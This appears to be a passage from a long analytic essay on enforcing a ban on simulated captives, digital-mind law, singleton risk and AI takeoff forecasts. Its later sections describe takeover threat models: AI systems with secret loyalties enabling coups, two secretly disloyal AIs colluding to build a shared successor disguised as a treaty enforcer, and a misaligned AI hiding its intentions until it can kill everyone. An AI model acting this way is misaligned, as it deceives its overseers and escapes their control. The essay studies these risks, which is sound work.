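They propose protecting the owners' privacy by using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to the computer, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of the inspection. If its source code were public, the owner and the authorities could check how it worked. The inspector resembles the short-lived police copies in *The Age of Em*, but it need not be a copy of a person.

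The inspector would still have to recognize a simulated person, which nobody knows how to do reliably, and even a low error rate would produce many false accusations. If 10,000 of 10 billion computers held captives, an inspector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others would accuse about 10 million innocent owners. Only about one accusation in a thousand would be correct. If a second inspector, equally accurate and with independent errors, also had to flag a machine before its owner was accused, false accusations would fall to about 10,000, and about half of all accusations would be correct. But two inspectors built on the same theory of consciousness would tend to make the same mistakes.

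Inspectors would also have to be there at the right time. A private owner's computer might simulate fifty years in a medieval town in only 83 minutes. An inspector who checked for a moment at a random time each day would have about a 6% chance of catching it. Inspection would therefore have to be continuous, or the computer would have to keep records its owner couldn't alter, and either arrangement comes close to Yudkowsky's Sysop.

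Controlling the supply of computing power is less intrusive. An authority could license the factories that make advanced chips, and look for undeclared computers by their electricity use and heat. This would make it difficult to simulate a whole civilization in secret. It wouldn't protect a single captive, because a limit on computing speed would slow the simulation without preventing it. Bostrom's estimates for simulating a human brain start at 10¹⁴ operations per second. If the lowest estimate is right, a computer limited to a tenth of that could still run a person at a tenth of normal speed, given enough memory.

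Encryption is harder to deal with, and Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that it may make some things easier to hide. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data it can't read. As a toy example, suppose you want a stranger to add 5 and 7 without learning either number. You add a secret 100 to the first and a secret 200 to the second. The stranger adds 105 and 207 and returns 312, and you subtract 300 to get 12. Real schemes are far more complicated, and the most powerful can in principle run any program this way. An inspector with full access to the machine would see only meaningless numbers, even if it were simulating a town full of people.

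For now, the technique is extremely slow. If it slowed a program a thousandfold, the 83-minute town would take 58 days; a millionfold slowdown would make it 158 years. Cheaper hardware or better methods might change that. An authority could also forbid any large computation that its inspectors can't read, or require a mathematical proof that the contents are harmless. Owners with nothing to hide would have a reason to supply the proof, so refusing would look more suspicious.

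But the authority could not safely switch off an encrypted computer whose owner had destroyed the key. If the computer were simulating people, cutting the power would kill them, perhaps against their wishes, while leaving it on might prolong torture that the authority could not see or otherwise stop.

Distance would also make a ban harder to enforce. Karnofsky notes that digital people could live anywhere computers can run, including on a server light-years from anyone who might want to intervene. If a colony 100 light-years away began abusing its inhabitants, the news would take a century to reach Earth, and help would take at least another century to arrive. If the inhabitants ran at a thousand times human speed, they would live through at least 200,000 years before help came.

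The enforcers would therefore have to travel with the colonists from the beginning. Bostrom and Shulman expect advanced AI to make this possible, because engineers could make any number of exact copies of a mind committed to a particular law. A copy on each ship could then enforce the ban in its colony without orders from home.

### Keeping the ban without a ruler

Several powers could in principle agree on all of this. Bostrom and Shulman call the AIs that would enforce such an agreement "treaty bots" and describe two ways for rivals to trust one. The rivals could build it together and keep it simple enough for both to understand, but this would fail if one side could hide a flaw that the other couldn't find. Or the less skilled side could design the bot and the more skilled side inspect it, so that neither had to accept a machine it couldn't understand. This would work only if the less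 skilled side could build a bot good enough for the job. Bostrom and Shulman think AI will help more with enforcing agreements than with reaching them.

States might be reluctant to sign a ban. Saad imagines brain emulations arriving in 2090 and some countries banning their labour, partly on ethical grounds. In this scenario, investment moves to countries that allow it, and opposition fades until emulations dominate the workforce nearly everywhere. Bostrom and Shulman similarly worry that the most ethical countries or companies could burden themselves so heavily that they fall behind, and they prefer rules that many parties adopt together.

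This pressure is much weaker for the simulations nigerweiss had in mind. A country that forbids its citizens to simulate a private medieval town loses some entertainment but no important industry. A ban on simulating captives for fun should therefore survive competition better than a ban on digital labour, as long as enforcers can tell the two uses apart.

Two treaties from the last century show what makes such agreements work. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations ratified it, and production of the chemicals has fallen by about 99%. But in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

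The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 with no system of inspections, did much worse. The Soviet Union was a founding member and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments began to grasp the size of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

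No world government enforced either treaty, so the absence of a singleton doesn't explain why one held and the other was so badly violated. Much of the difference comes from how easily violations can be detected. CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere, where anyone can measure it, while a secret laboratory is discovered only through an accident or a defector. Industry also had substitutes for the banned gases, which made compliance cheaper.

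Simulations may be even easier to hide than secret laboratories. Nothing escapes from them, and their owner could run the whole operation with software that would not defect. A treaty without inspectors inside the computers would probably fail much as the weapons convention did. A social norm alone would do worse, because it would least affect the few people who want captives. Saad similarly reasons that if advanced civilizations don't create intelligent simulations, they probably have central control or near-universal compliance, because otherwise some smaller group would create them once doing so took few resources.

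Even the Montreal Protocol did not prevent every violation. One large leak took years to find and stop, and by then the gas was in the air. So nigerweiss's prediction could come true even under a treaty this successful, though such a treaty might still save nearly all of the potential victims.

### Digital minds in the law

A ban also needs a law under which simulated people can be wronged. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, whether they run on neurons or chips and whether they were born or built. Equal status doesn't always mean equal treatment. For example, the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies so that nobody gains by making them.

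They also say that nobody should create suffering minds for entertainment, and that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it. For current systems, they ask AI companies to appoint someone to consider the interests of digital minds, and to store enough information to reconstruct their most advanced systems later, perhaps spending about 0.1% of the cost of running them. In 2023 they thought it premature to call for government regulation.

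Several American states have since legislated in the opposite direction. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), legislators in 12 states have introduced bills since 2022 to deny legal status to AI systems, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed them into law. AIs are not legal persons under current US law, so these laws mainly stop judges from recognizing them as such. Idaho's law, the first, also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and environmental entities. Tennessee's excludes AI from the legal meaning of "human being", "life" and "natural person". It passed the state House 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

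Other bills would settle the question of consciousness as well. A Missouri bill, summarized in the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769*, would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under state law. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would do much the same, and its definition of AI begins with any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions". A perfect emulation of a human brain would seem to fit that description. If Ohio passed the bill and kept it unchanged, a resident who had become an em could be legally non-sentient.

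In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Tony Rost points out that none of the bills and laws he examined expires or provides for a review of the science. He suggests a ten-year limit, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. Britain set up a standing committee on animal sentience to advise Parliament as knowledge improves. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law in a case that was pending in June 2026.

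Denying AIs legal personhood would not rule out a ban on abusing them, since cruelty to dogs is a crime even though dogs aren't legal persons. Declaring that no AI can feel anything is a much greater obstacle to a ban, because a law against cruelty presupposes that the victim can suffer. The legislators had practical concerns, such as companies blaming their software for accidents, and they could address those without legislating about consciousness.

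AI Frontiers also distinguishes between making an AI liable for damage, protecting it from harm and giving it a vote, which the bills treat as one legal status. A simulated captive mostly needs protection from harm. Granting all three at once would be risky, because a company could create huge numbers of voters. The best reform for simulated people would be a narrow right not to be held or hurt, which somebody outside the computer could enforce on their behalf.

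### When a shared ban counts as a singleton

Suppose many powers enforce one ban everywhere, with inspectors in every computer and treaty bots on every ship. Bostrom might say this world has a singleton, since he counts a shared moral code as one if it coordinates behaviour across the whole society.

A ban on one practice would not by itself create a singleton. Powers that agreed about simulations could still go to war over territory, and no single authority would control taxation. But inspectors able to find a hidden simulated captive could also find a hidden weapon, a conspiracy or undeclared income. Powers that built and trusted such an inspection system would have solved much of the problem of policing one another, and might well use it for other purposes. A more effective shared ban would therefore bring the world closer to having a singleton.

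This affects nigerweiss's argument, which moves from "no singleton" to "nobody stops the owner". As an example, a shared code might keep the ban in ten of a hundred possible futures with many competing owners. If those ten don't count as singletons, the argument fails in a tenth of the futures it covers. If they do count, it covers only the other ninety and never fails, but only because the definition has removed the exceptions. The choice of definition doesn't change what happens to the people in any of these futures.

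Hanson's forecast is also compatible with those ten futures. He expects many owners to compete for wealth, and they could do so under a common code, much as companies compete under one country's laws. But such a code may be unlikely. Sotala and Gloor doubt that a world government or a convergence of values will emerge soon, and consider a superintelligence the most likely way for a singleton to form.

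### The danger of a ruler nobody can correct

A single ruler might be the surest way to enforce the ban, but it would also be the most likely to make a mistake permanent. Inspectors who search for people simulated without their consent could also search for dissidents. Bostrom worries that nothing outside a bad singleton could correct it, and Karnofsky expects that digital societies could lock in either human rights or tyranny for a very long time.

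A ruler would have to be very reliable to be worth having just to stop people from simulating captives. Suppose that without a ruler, private owners would use a millionth of the world's computing power for captives. Now suppose a ruler stops them all, but there is a 1% chance that the ruler is bad and uses a thousandth of the computing power for captives of its own. The expected share is then one part in 100,000, ten times as much as without a ruler.

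If competition itself produces suffering, a world without a ruler could be much worse than one with a moderately risky ruler. Bostrom points out that we don't know whether happy emulations would be the most productive. If anxious workers produced more, profit-seeking owners would fill their computers with them, and far more than a millionth of computing power could go to running miserable minds. Hanson expects emulations to be mostly happy in their work, but Sotala and Gloor observe that this depends on profit and well-being happening to coincide.

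One of Shulman's arguments favours many powers over a singleton. Some of them might use part of their resources to create minds as happy as possible, and a few might create minds that suffer as much as possible. If benevolence is even slightly more common than cruelty, and happiness and suffering are equally easy to produce, the happy minds would outnumber the miserable ones. A singleton without compassion might create no happy minds at all. But this argument is about total happiness and suffering. Other minds' happiness doesn't help someone held captive in a simulation, and the happy minds wouldn't have agreed to be created either.

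Some arrangements would reduce the danger without giving up enforcement. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies, so that one could learn from another's failure. Bostrom and Shulman want several parts of society to jointly control any autonomous security force, and they warn against making permanent choices early, especially ones that would remove the will to reverse them. Simulation inspectors could work under the same conditions, with power only to free captives and with no single government able to change their instructions.

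Such a system would miss some captives, and it would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to seize control of every computer at once. Until someone knows how to make a singleton trustworthy, it would still be the better choice, because people could repair a flawed treaty later but might never be able to replace a bad singleton.

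## What AI progress since 2014 says about the two forecasts

People will get to choose between a treaty and a single ruler only if no AI project takes control first. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published six years after Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate, examines how a project might do that. The project would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology or other means large enough to let it take control of the world.

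Whether anyone gets that far ahead depends partly on how fast AI improves. Bostrom expressed this speed as the skilled effort going into improving the system divided by what he called recalcitrance, the effort that each further improvement takes. A good enough system can contribute some of the effort itself. Suppose outside researchers contribute 100 units and the system 10. Doubling the system's ability then raises the total from 110 to 120, or by 9%. If the system instead contributes 1,000 units, doubling its ability raises the total from 1,100 to 2,100, or by 91%. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, a point Bostrom called the crossover, progress can speed up sharply unless recalcitrance rises as fast as the effort does.

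Bostrom expected the leading project to be between a few months and a few years ahead of its nearest rival. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in days, the leader would probably finish before anyone else had started. If that took decades, rivals would have time to catch up, and several powers would probably arrive together. He thought a takeoff lasting months or years could lead to either outcome. As in the 2008 debate, the outcome depends on the length of the lead compared with the speed of improvement.

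The holder of a decisive strategic advantage might also decline to use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't try to conquer the world. Bostrom thought an AI would be less likely to hold back. Human leaders are reluctant to gamble what they already have, and they depend on subordinates who may refuse to go along, but an AI might have neither reason for restraint.

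### What the debaters got right and wrong

We can now check several of the claims that Hanson and Yudkowsky made in 2008.

| Claim | Who made it | How it looks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brain emulations will arrive before human-level AI | Hanson | Very unlikely |
| A general learning method will beat knowledge entered by hand | Yudkowsky | Right |
| A capable AI must inherit a vast amount of human knowledge | Hanson | Right for language models |
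| AI systems will trade knowledge in standard formats | Hanson | Mostly wrong, since developers usually retrain from raw data |
| A small team with a few deep insights can get far ahead | Yudkowsky | Wrong so far, since the leaders are rich companies |
| Leaks and competition will keep the leading projects close | Hanson | Right so far |
| Above some threshold, an AI will improve itself extremely fast | Yudkowsky | Untested |

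Today's leading AI systems are large language models. Developers train one general design, usually the transformer that Google researchers introduced in 2017, to predict the next piece of text. The same model can then translate, write programs and answer legal questions. This approach is much closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to Lenat's plan of typing in common sense one fact at a time. But the models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson said a machine would have to.

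The best early evidence for Yudkowsky was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to nil. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that a simple, general design could quickly overtake all the knowledge people had accumulated. Hanson answered that one impressive system is weak evidence of how uneven progress is across the whole field. Language models have since given Hanson's side more support, because they started from accumulated human knowledge.

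The amount of computation needed for training has counted most against Yudkowsky's picture of a small team. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That is about two million times what one processor core could do in a century, the amount Yudkowsky considered in 2008, and GPT-4 still didn't "foom", or rapidly improve itself into a superintelligence. OpenAI finished the training in months because it could pay for thousands of much faster processors running at once.

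Better ideas have mattered too. Epoch combines results from more than 50 tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-4 scored 126. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148, and Epoch estimates that training it took about a quarter of the computation used for GPT-4. Yudkowsky was right that better designs can be worth more than extra hardware. But a rival on another continent had these improvements less than three years after GPT-4, as Hanson would have expected. Some of the gain may also have come from distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's answers. Distillation lets knowledge pass between AI systems without the common format that Hanson thought they would need.

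In September 2021, Yudkowsky conceded in written comments to the investor Jaan Tallinn that deep learning (the training of large, many-layered neural networks) had scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than his arguments to Hanson had implied. He didn't count this as a point for Hanson, who had expected AI to take far longer still. That is fair on speed, but it doesn't help his case on who wins, because rapid progress shared among several companies is closer to Hanson's future than to a foom.

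He also restated his view that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would almost certainly become superintelligent. Before reaching that level, AI might go through a period of rapid improvement just because developers add computing power, and he made no firm prediction about how fast that improvement would be. On this account, all AI progress since 2014 belongs to that earlier period, so nothing so far could have refuted his main claim.

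On the other side, Christiano now makes much of Hanson's argument. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) explains that Hanson's version has become less relevant because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. Christiano predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasons that someone can usually build a slightly worse version of an invention a little earlier, and that a slightly worse version of a transformative AI would already be very useful. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

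Yudkowsky objects that no slightly less destructive version preceded the first atomic bomb. He also thinks governments could keep useful AI off the market for years, so economic statistics would show little before the end. World output still takes decades to double, and neither prediction has been tested yet.

### How close the race is

In July 2026 Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI published how long each model had held the top score on the index. GPT-4 led for 352 days. Seventeen models then took the lead in turn up to June 2026, each for less than 100 days, with a median of about seven weeks.

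That description is misleading because the new leading model often comes from the same company as the old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024, and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so the company led continuously for more than six months. By the scores Epoch lists, OpenAI's models were first for all but about three weeks between 10 June 2025 and the end of June 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead from them in November 2025.

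OpenAI has been first most of the time, but its lead has usually been tiny. In June 2026 its best model scored 161.3 and Anthropic's scored 161.0, with an uncertainty of several points in each score. Epoch also recalculates old scores as it adds tests, and in its May 2026 version, Google led for two weeks in February and March.

People also rate the leading models almost equally. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from the Arena Leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. If these scores work like the chess ratings that inspired them, people would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. Votes on chat answers may not reflect differences in harder work, such as AI research.

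nigerweiss's many rich owners would need capable AI too, and they might get it from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated how far the best of these trailed the best closed models. For each day from January to late May, they looked for the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better than the best open one. The average lag was four months. It grew to six when they required the open model actually to have the higher score. The average gap was 8 points, and since the top score has lately risen by about 15 points a year, that also works out at roughly six months.

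The true lag may be longer than four months. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. A LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models*, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the lag nearly eight months. However, its private results could exaggerate the gap if the outside companies hosting the open models ran them badly.

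Most of these gaps are at or below the short end of the range Bostrom expected. If the gaps stay this small, one company could win outright only if the decisive stage took a few months or less. But the gaps are measured between released models, and Epoch warns that the leading companies sometimes hold back their best systems for safety or commercial reasons. A company that was about to pull away would have strong reason to do so.

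### How much AI speeds up its own development

Yudkowsky's foom requires AI to do AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, published an index of how much of the company's research Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses an Epoch scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it does most of the task from a general instruction under human supervision, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading" the work. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5.

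Anthropic rated its own work, using internal records such as Slack messages, so for now outsiders have to take the figures largely on trust. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company plans to bring in independent evaluators and intends the index to measure how close the industry is to a model that builds its successor unaided.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. In a separate risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but, in its view, not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes that report.

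Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how Claude can lead so much of the work without doubling the work's speed. If AI does a share *p* of a project instantly, the project goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast, because people still do the rest at their own pace. If we treat Anthropic's 26% as a share of time, the project would go only 1.35 times as fast. Doing 90% of the work at double speed and the rest at the old speed would make the project 1.8 times as fast. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

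Other measurements point in the same direction but don't show how much faster AI itself is improving. Lee and Thomas Kwa of Epoch AI examined contributions to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The share of working days on which contributors added code representing a very large amount of effort rose from about 2% in spring 2025 to about 8% a year later. This evidence is valuable because it comes from outside OpenAI, but it covers only one program. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data, a much easier job than finding new results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later.

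AI now contributes substantially to its own improvement, which it didn't in 2008, but Anthropic, at least, has not reached Bostrom's crossover. People still direct or supervise the work and carry out its slowest steps. But the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is a reason not to assume that the crossover is far off.

### How one power could still win

A close race today is weak evidence about the race after crossover, partly because of Amdahl's law. If AI does half of the research instantly, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the acceleration therefore comes at the end, when the last human bottlenecks disappear. Suppose one company reaches 99% seven weeks before its rival, which stays at 90% until then. In that time the leader would do research that would have taken more than thirteen years at the old pace, and the rival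 would do about sixteen months' worth.

These figures are upper limits, because automated research also takes time and needs computers for its experiments. In reply to the general argument, Christiano says that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, so rivals will speed up too. In this example, rivals would speed up but would still lose.

Researchers at Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, have studied whether progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 work focuses on a number *r*, which is how many times the software's efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. If *r* is 1, each doubling of the total takes as long as the last. If *r* is 1.2, each takes about 13% less time than the one before, and if *r* is 0.8, each takes about 15% more. In a follow-up with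 Tom Houlden, Davidson estimated a 60% or so chance that this feedback loop would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These judgements rest on uncertain estimates of *r*, and the loop could stall if experiments need more chips. Still, compressing three years into one could be enough to turn a lead of a few months into a serious advantage.

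A singleton could also begin with a coup. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers and officials to obey, and can fail if enough of them refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that AI could remove this protection by doing the soldiers' and officials' jobs. A head of government might commission AI systems that are loyal to him personally, or someone at an AI company might build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later adopts.

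Competition between companies offers little defence against this, because a would-be dictator needs only one willing supplier, which needn't be the leading company. But a dictator who took over one country would still have to deal with all the other countries before ruling the world.

One way to do that without attacking anybody would be to outgrow them, which Davidson examined in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025). If country A produces 60% of the world's output, and it and the rest of the world both grow at 5% a year, their shares never change. But with AI, a larger economy could run more artificial researchers and so might grow faster. If each side's growth rate is proportional to its current output, with A starting at 6% a year and the others at 4%, then after sixteen and a half years A's output has risen a hundredfold and the others' has almost tripled, so A produces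 98% of the total.

The example leaves out trade and copying, either of which would help the rest of the world keep up. A country with 98% of world output might also be unable to make a poor country with nuclear weapons obey it. If any country outgrows the rest soon, the United States looks most likely to. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

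States could also create a central authority by agreement. Anthropic has called for a verifiable way for companies in several countries to slow down or pause together. It argues that one laboratory stopping alone would only change who leads, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Governments don't seem ready for such an agreement. When Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for regulation and a broader slowdown in September 2026, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

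Yudkowsky doubts that even a disaster caused by AI would push governments into useful action. He pointed out in 2021 that COVID-19 had killed 600,000 Americans and changed American institutions very little. If states did agree to act, the inspections they needed would bring the world closer to a singleton, as would inspections to enforce a shared ban on simulations.

Finally, several AIs could each control part of the world and then combine. Suppose one AI controls 60% of all resources and another controls 40%. If their chances of winning a war match those shares, and the war would destroy a third of all resources, the first can expect 40% of the original resources from fighting and the second about 27%. Both do better if they jointly build a successor that uses 60% of the resources for the first one's goals and 40% for the second's. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues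 published in 2025, an American and a Chinese AI that are both secretly disloyal to their makers strike such a deal. They design a common successor, which humans mistake for a way to enforce a peace treaty.

Such a merger requires each AI to verify what the successor will do. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that AIs could inspect one another's code. For simulated people, a merger might be the best route to a singleton, provided that at least one party cares about them. An AI with a small share of the world's resources could ask for a ban on simulating people without their consent, and the others might agree if they had little interest in running such simulations. That AI would have nothing to bargain with if someone else had won outright.

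### What Hanson and Yudkowsky expect now

Hanson still expects a whole economy to take off. In a 2024 debate with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he said human-level AI could take another century. He bases this on how slowly machines have been taking over people's jobs. When the change comes, he expects the world economy to double every two months. In *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear*, a 2023 blog post, he compares worrying about AI to worrying about any descendants whose values will differ from ours.

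Hanson puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%, because several things he finds doubtful would all have to be true. Seven independent assumptions with a 50% chance each have a joint chance of about 0.8%. Shapira replied that they aren't independent. For instance, an AI that has improved enormously in a short time and has its own goals has probably also escaped its monitors. If the first assumption has a 50% chance and each of the others has a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the joint chance is 27%. Shapira is right that the assumptions depend on one another, but these numbers are no better founded than Hanson's.

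Hanson would wait for jobs to start disappearing faster before trying to deal with the danger. That seems like a poor warning sign for a foom, because a company could automate nearly all of its own research while most lawyers and nurses still had jobs. The figures Anthropic now publishes would show that automation years before national employment statistics did.

Hanson and Shapira also disagreed in their debate about how innovations spread. Hanson thinks growth depends even more on the spread of innovations than on their invention, and that this has always favoured large, open economies. Shapira answered that an innovation spreads almost instantly inside a single AI. Anthropic is an intermediate case. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were at work on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A discovery could reach all of them long before it reached a competitor.

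So far, Hanson's forecast of a multipolar world has held up better than his forecast that ems would bring it about.

Yudkowsky has become much more certain and pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would wipe out humanity. Developers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing in its goals, so the drives it ends up with may not be the ones they wanted. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for seeking out sugar, which provides energy, but people later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI trained to please people would similarly pursue something else once it had better options.

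The book's argument doesn't depend on one company being far ahead. If no company can control the AI it builds, it doesn't matter to the victims whose AI becomes superintelligent first. Yudkowsky and Soares want states to stop the race by treaty, and suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Yudkowsky now prefers an agreement among many powers to a benevolent machine in charge of everything.

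A misaligned winner would still become a singleton by default. In his 2021 comments, Yudkowsky said that an AI would kill everybody partly to stop them from building a second superintelligence that could compete with it. He expected it to hide its intentions and keep waiting even after its chance of success passed 90%, until the added certainty no longer justified further delay. If he is right, people would see an ordinary, close commercial race until the AI killed them.

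His confidence is hard to justify from the evidence so far. Current models do sometimes pursue goals that their developers didn't intend, but nobody has observed what happens to such goals in a system far beyond human ability, and better methods could arrive before such a system does. The effort that companies put into the problem doesn't settle the question either. Raj reports that in one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. Anthropic cautions that this is an imperfect measure, because safety research can take a lot of time but little computation.

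The change in Yudkowsky's view alters what his forecast implies for simulated people. In 2001 he expected the winner to be Friendly and to protect every conscious mind, so it was natural for nigerweiss to think simulated people would benefit if he was right. Yudkowsky now expects the winner to care about nobody, and such an AI might run the simulations itself.
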